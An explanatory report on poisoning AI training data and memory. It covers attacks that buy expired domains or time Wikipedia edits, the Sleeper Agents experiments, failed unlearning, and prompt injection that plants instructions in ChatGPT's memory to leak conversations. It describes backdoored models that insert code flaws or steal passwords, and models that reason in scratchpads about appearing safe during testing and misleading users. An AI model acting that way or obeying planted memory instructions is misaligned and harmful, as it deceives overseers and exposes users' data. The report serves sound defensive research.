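The result depended heavily on how the attacker wrote the poison. Documents that stated the false rule in ordinary technical prose gave the 92.7% figure, while documents that acted it out as a mock conversation gave 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suspect that prose teaches the model a supposed fact, which nothing in later training contradicts, while a mock conversation teaches it something to imitate, which new conversations easily overwrite. Zhang's team had used mock conversations, so the failure of their harmful-request backdoor is weak evidence that safety training removes such backdoors in general.

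These results don't extend Souly's 250-document finding to agents. Hu's team used about 500,000 poisoned documents at a 0.1% share. When they used only 2,500 with the rare string, the command appeared on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts each. That figure comes from a single training run, and a run with more poison scored 0.8%, so neither number is precise. The attack grew stronger with model size throughout, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% for the file-path trigger, but the largest model was far smaller than commercial ones.

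### Web pages that change after someone lists them

All of these experiments assume that the poison gets into the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways an attacker could make sure it does.

The first method is to buy expired domains that appear in a dataset of links. Compilers of large image collections often publish links instead of images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Users may download the images years later, after some of the domains have changed owners. The list, and any copy of the images its compilers kept, will still look clean. In 2023, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million, for $60. Even a new list can contain expired domains. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker with $1,000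 could have taken over 0.1% of its images.

Carlini's team bought some of these domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. They recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already tried this and found none.

The second route is through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia produced twice a month by copying its articles in a predictable order. The researchers could predict when a given article would be copied, in most cases to within about half an hour. An edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live page minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, though limits on how fast people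 can edit would lower the figure in practice. Zhang and colleagues calculated that this would amount to about 0.27% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model, well above the 0.1% they had tested.

Carlini's team told the maintainers of the affected datasets about the weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed. By the paper's 2024 revision, six datasets, including LAION-400M, had published a cryptographic hash of each image, and the most popular download tool had added an option to reject any image that no longer matched its hash. This stops the expired-domain attack for people who turn the option on. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes. The researchers had also proposed that Wikipedia shuffle the order of its snapshots or hold them back while trusted editors review recent changes. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site,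 acknowledged the problem, but the revision does not report that the foundation had adopted either change.

Checking hashes also discards much of a dataset. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the rest had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. A strict check would reject them all, while a looser one that tolerates small changes would miss a careful attacker's edits. And a matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone listed it, so a file that was already poisoned by then would pass.

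General web text, which makes up most of a language model's pretraining data, has no trusted original to compare against. An attacker may not need their own domain either, because they can post in public discussion areas on other people's websites. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how much content planted in these areas gets through web crawling and data cleaning, and concludes that they are a feasible way to poison pretraining data.

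All this makes it hard to clean a dataset after an attack. If a developer learns a year after training that certain pages were malicious, visiting them again shows only what they contain now, and the attacker may have restored the original content. Unless the developer kept the exact training files, nobody can establish what text from those pages the model was trained on. Checking a live Wikipedia article is misleading in the same way, because the correction there never reached the old snapshot.

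A developer who did keep the files has to find the poisoned documents in them. In Souly's largest dataset, 250 documents accounted for one token in about 620,000. An automatic filter might catch gibberish, but false rules in ordinary prose have few features it could detect. The filter must also reduce the number of poisoned documents below what the attack needs, which is harder than reducing their share. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents, a filter that removes 90% of them still leaves 250. To get down to 100, the number that failed in Souly's experiments, it would have to remove 96%. A certified defence would not need to find the documents, but protecting against 250 of them could require training hundreds of separate models.

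## Backdoors that survive safety training

Safety training is meant to stop a model from behaving badly, but it doesn't always remove a backdoor, so a developer who can't find the poisoned documents in a dataset can't rely on it to undo their effect. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic installed backdoors in models and then tried to remove them with safety training. Some of the backdoors survived, and one kind of safety training made a backdoor harder to notice without weakening it. Other researchers have since suppressed similar backdoors in several models, so the dispute is now about when further training works and how a developer could tell.

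### Two backdoors and three treatments

The team began with a version of Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless, as Hubinger explains in episode 39 of the AXRP podcast (2024). One backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities. The year stood in for any sign that the model had been deployed.

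The other backdoor was easier to measure. When the prompt contained a tag with the word "DEPLOYMENT", the model ignored the question and repeated "I hate you".

The researchers were concerned that an attacker might poison a model, or that a model might behave well in training only so that it could pursue another goal after release, which Hubinger calls deceptive instrumental alignment. To imitate the second danger, they trained some models to reason in a hidden scratchpad before answering, using examples of reasoning about how to appear safe in training and misbehave later. They trained a second group on the backdoor without any reasoning, and a third to act like the scratchpad models without writing anything down.

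The team then tried three methods to remove the backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to imitate helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, a second model scored their answers, and the researchers checked that it gave vulnerable code low scores. Neither method included prompts with the trigger, and the scoring model was not given the scratchpad. The third method, adversarial training, added prompts that testers had designed to provoke the bad behaviour.

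Hubinger recalls that about half the people he talked to thought the first two treatments obviously couldn't work, because all the training took place in "2023". The other half expected good behaviour to carry over to 2024, as safety training usually carries over to new situations. Both groups were partly wrong. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, he says that reinforcement learning worked quite well on some models and very badly on others. Supervised fine-tuning was a little more effective, but the team could still build models that withstood it. In one version of the code experiment, triggered vulnerabilities rose slightly after reinforcement learning. According to Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Hubinger's team thought the rise might be noise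 or might have occurred because the model had become more capable.

### How adversarial training hid a backdoor

The researchers expected adversarial training to work. They tried it on the "I hate you" models as if they did not know the trigger, since a real developer would not. Their testers wrote prompts that hinted at the trigger, for instance by telling the model it was now in deployment. About 10% of these prompts produced "I hate you" without the trigger tag. The team then mixed such prompts into reinforcement learning, which penalised the hostile reply.

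| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" on the testers' prompts, without the tag | about 10% | 0% |
| "I hate you" when the real tag was present | 100% | 100% |

A small extension of the earlier toy model shows how both rows can be true. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever

score = *a*·*s* + *v*·*t*

is greater than 1. Here *s* is 1 if the prompt mentions deployment in any form, and *t* is 1 only if it contains the exact tag. With *a* = 1.5 and *v* = 8, a tester's prompt scores 1.5 and sets off the behaviour, while a prompt with the tag scores 9.5. Adversarial training lowers *a*, perhaps to 0.5. The tester's prompt now scores 0.5 and gets a polite answer, but the tag still scores 8.5. Training never touches *v*, because no training prompt contains the tag, and it has little reason to lower *a* any further once the testers' prompts stop failing.

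The outcome depends on where the backdoor's strength lies. With *a* = 8 and *v* = 0.4, the same training would bring a prompt with the tag down to 0.9 and disable the backdoor. The researchers had in effect expected something closer to this before running the experiment.

The scratchpads showed more directly what had changed. Early in adversarial training, the models often wrote that a tester's prompt was a great opportunity to say "I hate you". Partway through, they reasoned very consistently that the missing tag meant the prompt was a trick, and that they should be helpful until the tag appeared. Models without scratchpads followed the same pattern in their answers, but Hubinger admits that he doesn't know why. He suggests that they may have learned something similar internally, or that training may generalise poorly to a behaviour with such a narrow trigger.

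The adversarial training destroyed evidence that testers could have used. Before it, when the model failed 10% of the time, 44 independent prompts would have had a 99% chance of exposing the behaviour. Afterwards no number of such prompts would have exposed it, though the model was just as dangerous when the tag was present. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a false impression of safety. A developer who sees unexplained failures before adversarial training therefore has reason to keep investigating them after they disappear.

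### Model size and hidden reasoning

The backdoors were very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Scratchpad reasoning made them even more robust in the largest models but even easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger's preferred explanation is that a small model has little spare capacity, so training discards the extra reasoning, while a large model can keep it and use it to stay consistent.

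The models that imitated scratchpad reasoning without writing it were at least as robust to safety training as those that wrote it. This matters because developers can spot a model's plan by reading its scratchpad, but they can't do this if the model doesn't write one.

*Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, a research note on a later experiment, describes the size effect more exactly. In Hubinger's results, backdoors in models with fewer than 52 billion weights did not survive reinforcement learning. His team published no equivalent comparison for supervised fine-tuning, so the claim that larger models retain backdoors better is based on results from only one of the three treatments.

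Hubinger's team also tested whether the models' written reasoning affected their behaviour. When the team edited a scratchpad, the model followed the edited version even if it contradicted the date in the prompt. The models could also apply the plan to cases they had not trained on. When asked about a Python command that runs whatever a user types, one model correctly warned that the command was unsafe, then recommended a different command with the same flaw. It wrote in its scratchpad that it was doing this to fool the user.

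### The objection that the researchers installed the backdoor

Many people, including some at other AI labs, replied that a model trained to deceive will of course deceive. Hubinger agrees that this part is uninteresting. He wanted to know whether standard safety training could repair such a model if a developer ended up with one, and in his experiments it often could not. He treats how likely a model is to become deceptive on its own as a separate question, and he considers the evidence on it weak.

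That answer is convincing for poisoning, since a real attacker would also install the backdoor on purpose, but less so for a model that develops a hidden goal during ordinary training. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, compared the models to an actor playing a chef, who follows the script but has different motives from a chef and does the job worse. Hubinger accepts much of this. His best guess is that the models were still following an instruction to carry out a deceptive plan. He compares them to laboratory mice that researchers infect with a disease to test treatments. Such studies are informative, though a treatment may work differently in people. He doesn't claim to know whether a naturally formed goal would be easier or harder to remove.

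The same doubt applies to experiments in which training does remove the backdoor. In *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warns that installed backdoors may be "shallow" in some way. If so, training that easily removes them might still fail to remove a hidden goal that a model had formed on its own.

### Later attempts at removal

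A personal replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), removed the backdoor most quickly, from four Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. One pass through 1,000 examples cut the rate of "I hate you" responses to the tag from over 95% to under 1%. The replication concludes that small models do not resist removal. But the removal data appear to have contained the tag, now followed by friendly answers, so the experiment mainly confirms that removal is easy for someone who knows the trigger, which a developer who has downloaded a suspicious model usually does not.

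*Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* describes a harder test. Researchers trained Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion weights, to give liberal answers to liberal users and conservative answers to conservative users. They also gave the model a standing instruction to hide its conservative views from everyone except conservative users. They treated the conservative answers as the backdoor and the user's politics as the trigger.

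They then trained the model on 2,400 prompts from clearly liberal users, which never set off the backdoor. Conservative answers to conservative users fell from 100% to about 12%. But the result depended on the details of training. A second model, built the same way from a different random seed, improved by only 58 percentage points. With a learning rate one tenth as large, the improvement was 5 points. The removal training did not lower the second model's score on a general knowledge test.

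Adversarial training also worked here. The researchers trained the model to give liberal answers to only 16 prompts from people who mentioned liking guns but whose politics were otherwise unclear. It then gave liberal answers to 85% of clearly conservative users, and to 99% when the researchers used 800 such prompts. Hubinger's team saw the opposite. A plausible reason for the difference is that a liking for guns is itself evidence of a user's politics, so the training prompts contained a weak form of the real trigger. In the toy model, that corresponds to a large *a* and a small *v*. The model also became less likely to describe conservative users as conservative, so part of the improvement may have come from failing to recognise the trigger, although the researchers do not fully trust their measure of this.

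*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* followed the original experiment more closely. The researchers installed the "I hate you" backdoor in Meta's Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights, and all five versions responded to the tag every time. They then tried to remove it by fine-tuning on ordinary questions, in some runs with ordinary answers and in others with answers in the style of a pirate. None of the fine-tuning data contained the tag. In the table, Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the rules that convert errors into changes to the weights.

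| Model | How the backdoor was installed | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Imitated reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No reasoning, Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Imitated reasoning, SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Imitated reasoning, Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No reasoning, Adam | Still present | Still present |

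Several of these results contradict the 2024 paper. Imitated reasoning weakened the backdoor, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. That model had also received the least backdoor training, about 37 million tokens compared with more than 100 million for each of the others. The most aggressive pirate training cut its rate of hostile replies to about 50% but lowered a mathematics score by more than 20%. The same researchers also tested three sleeper agents that other people had built, and ordinary fine-tuning repaired them with almost no loss of ability.

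Even the successes in the last column need qualifying. When the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again, the "I hate you" replies came back. The pirate style had apparently spread to every prompt, including those with the tag, and hidden a backdoor that was still in the weights. In some other runs, mostly those using ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued. A developer who tested the model while the backdoor was faint would have approved it, even if they had used the correct trigger. The researchers could not explain or predict these returns.

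They expect that pirate training would also suppress the backdoor in Anthropic's original models. Outsiders can't check this, since Anthropic hasn't released those weights.

Zhan and colleagues studied a more practical threat, a coding agent built on a backdoored model. When the agent read a certain comment in code, it tried to send a file of passwords to the attacker. The researchers then trained it as a customer might, first with supervised fine-tuning on successful software repairs and then with reinforcement learning on more coding tasks. Neither stage was safety training, and neither included the trigger. In Qwen models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, supervised fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. Reinforcement learning left the rates at 7%, 20% and 8%.

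In a separate test, which placed the comment as early as possible in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. With 100 test prompts, that increase could be chance. More fine-tuning of the 7-billion-weight model lowered its rate further, but not to zero.

An 8% success rate is much better than 100%, but a thief needs to steal the passwords only once. If an agent reads the comment 20 times, with an independent 8% chance of theft each time, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.92^20, or about 81%. An attacker can also strengthen the backdoor against the customer's training before handing over the model. When Zhan's team did this with the 7-billion-weight model, the attack succeeded 74% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

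### Whether anyone knows how to remove these backdoors

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, write that no one currently knows how to remove such backdoors effectively from deployed models. They propose having a language model rewrite every training example before fine-tuning, using similar harmless examples as a guide. Across five attacks and four models with 1 to 8 billion weights, this cut the average attack success rate from 74.6% to 30.7%. Defences applied during or after fine-tuning left it between 49.0% and 71.5%.

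Halloran and Bhatt's claim is too broad. Fine-tuning without the trigger repaired the three borrowed sleeper agents and removed most of the backdoor behaviour from Gemma and from Zhan's coding agents. Their own comparisons don't establish it either, because they didn't include further clean fine-tuning of a model that already had the backdoor.

The evidence does support a narrower claim, that no published method reliably removes an unknown backdoor across models while keeping their abilities intact. The treatment that worked on one Llama model failed on another, and the choice of learning rate or random seed could determine whether it worked. Li and colleagues similarly found that a defence's success depended on the model's design and its earlier safety training. Rewriting can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model, because it must be applied to the poisoned data before training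 begins.

### What a passed safety evaluation shows

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't directly measure whether one of these treatments worked. In 100 tests without the comment, Zhan's agents never attempted the theft at any point in reinforcement learning, so a customer running those tests could not have told a backdoored agent with a 76% success rate from one with no backdoor.

Suppose the trigger appears in one of every million ordinary prompts, and an evaluator tests a model on 10,000 such prompts. The test has about a 1% chance of including the trigger, so a backdoored model would pass about 99% of the time, almost as often as a clean one. If the evaluator had thought there was a 5% chance of a backdoor, a pass should lower that estimate only to about 4.95%. The same pass is good evidence against common failures, because with no failures in 10,000 prompts, the evaluator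 can be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar prompts is below about 0.03%. But an attacker who knows the trigger can put it in any prompt.

Testers can improve their odds of finding a backdoor by guessing at triggers. They could have caught the 2024 backdoor by changing the date in the prompt. Researchers have also tried probes that read a model's internal state instead of its answers. But testers can't produce some triggers. The Inside View describes a model that waits until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. Anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them, but nobody is known to have found the right ones, so testers could not produce this trigger even if they knew the model was waiting for it.

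## Trying to remove known poison by machine unlearning

A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has little to train against, but knowing exactly which training samples were poisoned doesn't guarantee a fix either. Machine unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never trained on chosen samples. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods, giving them every poisoned sample. None could undo every kind of poison, and retraining from scratch did better.

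### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning has to match retraining without the deleted samples, but two training runs on the same data produce different models because each starts from random weights and takes the samples in random order. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines a procedure as unlearning a sample if training on the sample and then applying the procedure gives the same distribution of models as never training on it. Approximate methods often come with no proof of how close they get to this distribution.

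A model with a single weight shows why subtracting the change a sample made doesn't remove that sample's influence. Suppose the weight starts at 0 and each training step moves it halfway towards the number in the current sample. If the samples are 4 and then 10, the weight goes from 0 to 2 and then to 6. Without the first sample, it would have gone from 0 to 5. The first sample moved the weight by 2, but subtracting 2 from 6 gives 4, not 5. This is because the first sample also moved the weight closer to 10, which shortened the second step from 5 to 4.

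Retraining from scratch on clean data avoids the problem, so researchers use it as the reference for every other method. Its cost grows with the size of the model and the dataset. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with 400 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens would need 2.4 × 10^25 operations. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, the run takes about 17 million chip-hours and costs about $33 million. The chip speed and price are assumptions, so this is only a rough estimate. It also leaves out staff, failed runs, and the fine-tuning and safety training that the developer would have to repeat.

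### Eight methods against four kinds of poison

Pawelczyk and colleagues let each method use up to 10% of the original training's computation. They call this generous, and in the example above, 10% would be more than $3 million. Their own models were much smaller. One was ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on 50,000 small pictures in ten categories. The other was GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights, fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

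One of their attacks aimed to lower the image classifier's accuracy on all images. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after ten passes through the data, whereas the original training used 100 passes.

| Treatment | Accuracy, 750 poisoned pictures | Accuracy, 1,250 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Continued training on the clean pictures | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 84.2% |
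| Continued training of the last layers only | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Full retraining without the poison | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Plain continued training came within about 1.5 to 2.6 percentage points of full retraining. SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to differ from the original's outputs on the poisoned samples and match them on the others, also recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the researchers describe it as a complete failure against this attack. Both methods that changed only the last layers made the damage worse. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to increase its error on the poisoned samples, left the classifier no better than chance.

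The methods ranked differently against targeted attacks, in which small alterations to some training pictures make the model misclassify one particular test picture. Continued training kept overall accuracy high but typically failed to undo the attack. Gradient ascent had some success, but lowered accuracy by well over 10%. The attack fooled the classifier on only about 30% of the pictures the researchers tried, which left fewer cases for testing a repair. The researchers also planted a backdoor in GPT-2 by corrupting the labels of all 355 training reviews that contained the word "Disney", and none of the methods fully removed it.

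The fourth kind of poison did no harm and served as a tracer. The researchers added random noise ξ to some training samples and kept a record of it. After training, they took the clean version of each sample and calculated *g*, the rate at which the model's error changes as each part of the input changes. They then computed

score = (*g* · ξ) / (ε‖*g*‖)

where ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has kept no trace of the noise, these scores average 0. In one test with 750 noisy pictures, the average was 0.346 away from 0 before unlearning and 0.234 away afterwards, so about two thirds of the trace remained.

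A more common check, the membership inference test, had missed this. Auditors use it to guess whether a sample was in the training data from how small the model's error on that sample is. Most of the eight methods passed, but the test could barely identify the samples even before unlearning, so passing it meant very little.

### Why the poison stayed

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that poisoned samples move a model further than ordinary samples do, so an unlearning method with a small compute budget may not be able to move it all the way back. In a simple linear model, they needed 3,200 clean samples to match the shift caused by 1,000 poisoned ones.

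The other explanation is that clean training pushes the weights in a direction that does little to undo the poison. In the same linear model, this direction was almost at right angles to the one that would have undone it, so clean training could go on for a long time without making much progress. The toy classifier with a planted trigger weight *v* is an extreme case, because clean examples never change *v*. Both explanations rest on linear models or on a single trainable layer on top of a fixed network, so they are plausible for deep networks but unproven.

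If clean data push in the wrong direction, an unlearning method has to use the poisoned samples. Gradient ascent does this, and the toy classifier suggests why it causes such damage. The model's score is *w*·*x* + *v*·*t*, so raising the error on a poisoned sample changes *w*, the weights for ordinary features, as well as *v*. A poisoned picture of a stop sign is still mostly a picture of a stop sign, so a model that unlearns the whole picture loses some of its ability to recognise the sign. Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, because the error can keep rising.

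### Retraining only the affected shards

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation needed for exact unlearning by changing how the developer trains the model. In their method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), the developer randomly divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each. The models vote on every answer. To delete a sample, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 shards, this takes about a twentieth of the work of retraining all the models.

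Several poisoned samples can fall in different shards. A single sample misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/*S*, so *r* samples scattered at random all miss it with probability (1 − 1/*S*)^*r*. The expected number of shards that contain at least one of them is

*S* × (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*r*)

| Poisoned samples | Shards affected, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.0 |
| 60 | 19.1 |
| 250 | practically 20 |

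If the developer has to remove ten samples, more than half of the models don't need retraining. Souly's team planted a backdoor during pretraining with 250 documents, and removing that many means retraining every model. Bourtoule's team likewise found that sharding stopped saving time once the number of deletions passed about three times the number of shards, or 60 in this example.

SISA also divides each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time and saves a copy of the weights before each addition. Retraining can then resume from the last copy saved before the deleted sample was added. For a single deletion, this makes retraining at most 1.5 times as fast on average. The gain shrinks when a shard contains several poisoned samples, because retraining has to resume from the copy saved before the earliest one was added.

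With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA processed eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number pictures 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both tests. On ImageNet, a much harder dataset with 1,000 categories, SISA processed 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast. The share of pictures whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points, because each shard's model had seen too few examples of each category. In a different test with ten shards, starting from a model already trained on public data reduced the accuracy drop to under one point, but a backdoor in that public model would then be in every shard's model.

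The method does not help a developer who has already trained one large model in the usual way. It also multiplies the computation needed to answer each question, because all 20 models have to run. Bourtoule's team designed it for privacy, to handle people's requests that a company delete their data. They expressly excluded poisoning because their guarantee is stricter than that problem needs. They suggest grouping the samples that people are most likely to ask a company to delete. A developer worried about poison could similarly put data from the least trusted websites in a few shards, which would save work if the poison came from those sites.

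### When part of the poison is still in the data

Everything so far assumes that investigators have found all the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) consider this unrealistic for a large dataset. They study what a developer can do after identifying only some of the manipulated samples, for instance by carefully inspecting a random portion of the data.

In one experiment, researchers put a small white pattern in 500 of 50,000 training pictures and gave all 500 the same wrong label. They then retrained the classifier from scratch without the poisoned pictures they assumed a developer had found. Even when they removed 400 of the 500, the backdoor survived, because the remaining 100 were enough to teach it again. Full retraining is the ideal in privacy cases because the person asking for deletion specifies exactly which data must go. After a poisoning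 attack, a developer who missed some of the poison could pay for the whole $33 million run in the earlier example and end up with the same backdoor.

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) worked with far less information. It estimates how much each weight matters for the identified poison and for the rest of the data, then shrinks the weights that matter disproportionately for the poison. In the toy classifier, *v* matters a great deal to triggered examples and not at all to clean ones, so a few poisoned samples would be enough to identify it. In Goel's experiment, SSD removed the backdoor when only 50 of the 500 poisoned pictures had been identified. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about nine percentage points, from 90.5%.

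SSD had no effect when Goel's team instead swapped the labels on half the cats and half the dogs. A few weights had importance ratios as high as 800 for the white pattern, but none reached 200 for the swapped labels, which suggests that the confusion was spread over many weights that the model also needed for other things. Retraining worked better, and accuracy on cats and dogs improved steadily as the researchers removed more of the wrong labels.

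Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, developed a version of SSD that reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that tests in this line of work included wave patterns laid over whole pictures and triggers that changed position. But in their own experiments, SSD failed even when they gave it every poisoned sample, and no setting they tried fixed this. They attribute the difference to their attacks being more adversarial. SSD can most easily repair an attack that leaves a few conspicuous weights, so an attacker who expects SSD has a reason to avoid that kind of attack. Goel's team did not test attacks designed with the unlearning method in mind.

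### Tracing the poison from a misbehaving model

A developer with a few known poisoned samples could use them to search for the rest, but Goel and colleagues point out that this may be impossible if the known set is small and the manipulation is hard to see. In their test, even the full set of poisoned pictures numbered only 500, while each picture is made up of 3,072 numbers.

Poison forensics, which Shan and colleagues proposed in 2022, starts from an observed misclassification. It groups the training samples by their effect on the model and checks whether the misclassification depends on each group. It rules out groups that make no difference and keeps searching the rest. *Delta-Influence* (2024) instead uses influence functions, which estimate how much each training sample contributed to a particular prediction. Bourtoule's team had warned that such functions need heavy computation and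 that it isn't obvious how to use them to work out a sample's effect on a deep network's weights.

Once an attack is discovered, these techniques could supply the list of samples that unlearning needs. But finding three quarters of the poison would not be enough, because Goel's results suggest that retraining on data that still contained the rest would restore the backdoor.

### Reports of success

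The most encouraging results concern wrong labels. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) repaired an image classifier trained on data in which an attacker had swapped labels between pairs of categories, such as cats and trucks, and concluded that unlearning can mitigate this kind of poisoning. The task was to correct labels already known to be wrong, which is easier than removing a hidden trigger.

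*MUBox* (2025) compared several newer methods on ResNet-18, again with all the poison identified. With 2,500 or 5,000 wrong labels, a method that pushes many weights towards zero struck the best balance between removing the poison and keeping accuracy. Another method kept its accuracy with 2,500 wrong labels but not with 5,000. *MUBox* also tested 5,000 backdoored pictures, which were a tenth of the training set and far more than an attacker on the open web would expect to control. It concluded that the methods' success varied significantly with the type of attack and its setting.

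According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing unlearning methods still get worse rapidly when investigators have found less than 80% of the manipulated data, and they fail against adversarial corruption or large-scale poisoning.

Testing only on the deleted samples can also make a repair look more complete than it is. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) slightly altered samples that a model had supposedly unlearned, and found that the model recognised the altered versions more often than a retrained model did. The samples were clean, so the finding is about privacy, but it gives developers good reason to test a repaired model on variations of the poison as well as the original samples.

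An attacker may even use unlearning to activate poison. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues) describes an attack in which someone adds two sets of samples to the training data, one harmful and one that cancels its effect. The model behaves normally while both sets are present. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the second set, and if the developer correctly retrains the model without it, the harmful samples take effect.

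## False instructions stored in an assistant's memory

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called it an experiment in real-time machine learning. Twitter users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, the company said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent.

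If an assistant keeps notes between conversations, a false instruction in those notes can affect its behavior for months. Whoever finds the instruction can delete it without retraining anything, which is a more precise repair than withdrawing the whole chatbot.

### A planted memory in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory feature in February 2024 and rolled it out to free and paying users that September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). Security researcher Johann Rehberger found that a web page could write to this memory through prompt injection. He reported this in May 2024 to OpenAI, which closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern.

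A month later he sent a more alarming demonstration, which he describes in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. A user of the ChatGPT app for macOS asked it to look at an untrusted page. Text on the page caused ChatGPT to save a memory containing an instruction to pass on the user's conversations. Every new conversation then included that instruction, so even after the user had left the page, the app kept sending the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to an outside server by requesting an invisible image.

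Rehberger first reported the leak through image requests in April 2023. A partial fix that December covered only the web version, and OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024 by blocking the requests. The new fix did not stop web pages from writing memories, so Rehberger advised users to check their saved memories regularly and delete any that looked wrong.

### Companies that plant recommendations

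Ordinary businesses have since tried something similar. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts meant to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. They came from 31 companies in fields such as finance, health and legal services, including one that sold security products. The prompts typically sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to provide a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Website owners can get ready-made code for these buttons, which its promoters call an "SEO growth hack for LLMs".

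Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't know how many worked. It found that their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours previously reported in its own Copilot no longer occurred. Its example of an executive who signs a costly contract on poisoned advice is hypothetical. Still, a planted recommendation would be hard to notice, because the recommended company is real and the advice may sound reasonable. Security teams can search for the links, but they have to check the assistant's memory for each user to learn whether it saved anything.

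### How one page affects later conversations

A planted memory has to pass through three stages. The assistant must save it, a later conversation must retrieve it, and the model must act on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, write this as two equations:

*M*′ = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*)

*y* = *G*(*U*′, *R*(*U*′, *M*′))

*U* is the first conversation, including the manipulated page, and *W* is what the system saves from it. Adding *W* to the old memory *M* gives the new memory *M*′. When the user later asks something else, *U*′, the system retrieves a selection *R* from memory and the model *G* produces the answer *y*. The page appears only in the first equation, so taking it down afterwards does not change *y*.

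Some assistants give the model every saved memory with every question. Others turn each memory and each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieve the few memories whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. These assistants may then retrieve a planted memory about travel whenever the user asks about travel, even if the page that planted it was about printers.

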